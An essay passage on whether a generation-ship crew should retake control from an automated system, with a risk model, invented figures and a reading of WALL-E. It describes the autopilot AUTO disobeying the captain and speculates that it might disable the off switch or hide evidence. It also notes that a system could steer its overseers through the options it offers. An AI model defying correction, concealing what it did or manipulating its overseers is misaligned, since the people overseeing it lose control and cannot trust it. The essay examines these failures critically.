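Suppose *a* is 0.0005 (one disaster in 2,000 years on average) and *b* is 0.0002. The limit on *r* is then about 0.0003 × 200, or 6%, with 200 years left, and about 0.6% with 20 years left. The exact limit for 200 years is 5.8%.

Waiting lowers the limit because fewer years remain in which to benefit. It also tends to raise *r*, because repairs make the ship differ more from its drawings, people forget more, and someone may remove the last manual valves to save weight. The table assumes that *r* starts at 3% and grows by 1% of its value each year.

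| Years waited | Years left | Limit on *r* | Actual *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 175 | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 150 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| 180 | 20 | 0.6% | 18% |

With these invented figures, restoration stops being worth the risk after about 45 years. Waiting can still make sense if the crew uses the time to prepare. If *r* is 8% today and ten years of inventories, tests and parallel decisions would cut it to 4%, the crew should wait, because the limit would fall only from 6% to 5.7% in that time.

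If *b* is greater than *a*, the limit on *r* is negative, so restoring control makes the ship more dangerous even if the change itself goes perfectly, and the harm grows with the number of years left. A crew might also be worse than the system at first and better later. Suppose *b* is 0.002 for the first ten years and 0.0002 for the remaining 190. The first ten years add 1.5 percentage points of risk and the later years save 5.7, so the limit on *r* drops to 4.2%.

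The weakness of this argument is that nobody aboard would know *a* or *b*. If *a* were 0.0005, the ship would probably go two centuries without a disaster, but it would still have a 37% chance of doing so if *a* were ten times higher. The crew would have to estimate *a* from near misses and *b* from its own results in parallel decisions and early transfers.

The calculation also adds up risks that fall on different people. With *r* at 3%, someone who has fifty years to live takes on that 3% risk, but the lower yearly risk afterward reduces their risk by only 1.5 percentage points over those fifty years. Most of the benefit goes to people who aren't born yet. Every generation could therefore have a selfish reason to leave restoration to the next one, even though restoring control now would make the ship safer overall.

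### The captain and the autopilot in WALL-E

In the animated film *WALL-E* (2008), people have lived aboard the starship Axiom for about 700 years. Its autopilot, AUTO, has an order from 2110 never to return to Earth. When a probe brings back a living plant, the captain argues that the order is out of date. AUTO replies, "Irrelevant, Captain" (quoted on IMDb's *WALL·E* page). The captain eventually fights his way to an off switch. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Otto's Manual Control* (2014) describes how AUTO, whose body is the ship's wheel, then becomes a manual control.

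The switch lets the captain steer the ship, but it doesn't change whose orders AUTO follows. AUTO disobeys him because it is following an order given in 2110 by someone it ranks above him, who has been dead for centuries. *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E* (2023) observes that AUTO seems to have no provision for a change in leadership, and that the captain did not know the order existed. If he switched AUTO back on, it would presumably go back to following that order. If AUTO had accepted his right to cancel it, he would not have needed the switch or any skill at steering.

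The film makes the captain's job easier than a real crew's would be. Once the plant is in a detector, the ship takes itself home, so he never has to navigate. The essay notes that he was lucky the switch worked, because AUTO could have disabled it beforehand. It speculates that earlier probes might have found plants that AUTO disposed of without telling anyone. That would explain how a conflict over who is in charge could stay hidden for centuries, since the captain and autopilot agree on everything until their orders differ.

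Treated as a thought experiment, the film suggests that a council could regain control of every valve and still have a system that follows the founders' orders. Before taking over any machinery, the council could ask the system which of its instructions the people aboard may cancel, then cancel a harmless one and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

### Whether to take control back at all

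Some people aboard would say that a system that runs the ship better than people can should stay in charge. If *b* really is greater than *a*, restoring human control will probably cause more deaths, including those of children who had no vote. The system has also run the ship for two hundred years, while the people who would replace it have no experience of running one. But its record covers only faults that have already happened, and may come from its own logs. Even an excellent record of keeping the tanks full doesn't entitle the system to decide questions that have no technical answer, such as whether the laundry or the harvest matters more.

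Others would want control back even if it made the ship somewhat less safe, because they value self-government for its own sake. Most people would think it wrong for foreign officials to run a country without its consent, even if they ran it better. People also learn to govern by doing it, so a crew that has to prove its competence first may never get the chance to learn. But mistakes in running a ship are more likely to kill everyone than mistakes in running a country, and the people who want to take that risk impose it on those who don't. The crew can at least estimate the added risk. If restoring control raised each person's yearly risk of death by 0.0003 on a ship of 1,500 people, there would be an average of 0.45 more deaths a year, or about one every two years. Supporters might disagree about whether that is acceptable, but they should know roughly how large the risk is before they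 vote.

A third group would leave the system running the equipment and take back only the power to set its goals and change its rules. For example, the council would decide that the laundry stays open in an epidemic, and the system would work out how to supply it. This keeps most of the system's skill and avoids much of the transition risk, since nobody has to learn to run a reactor. For a crew that has lost its technical skills, it is the easiest of the three positions to defend.

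In practice, though, a council that doesn't understand the plant may set goals that can't all be met, leaving the system to decide which to sacrifice. The system can also shape the council's choice through the options it presents. The council would still need independent meters, a simple fallback and people able to use both, or it could not enforce a rule that the system didn't follow.
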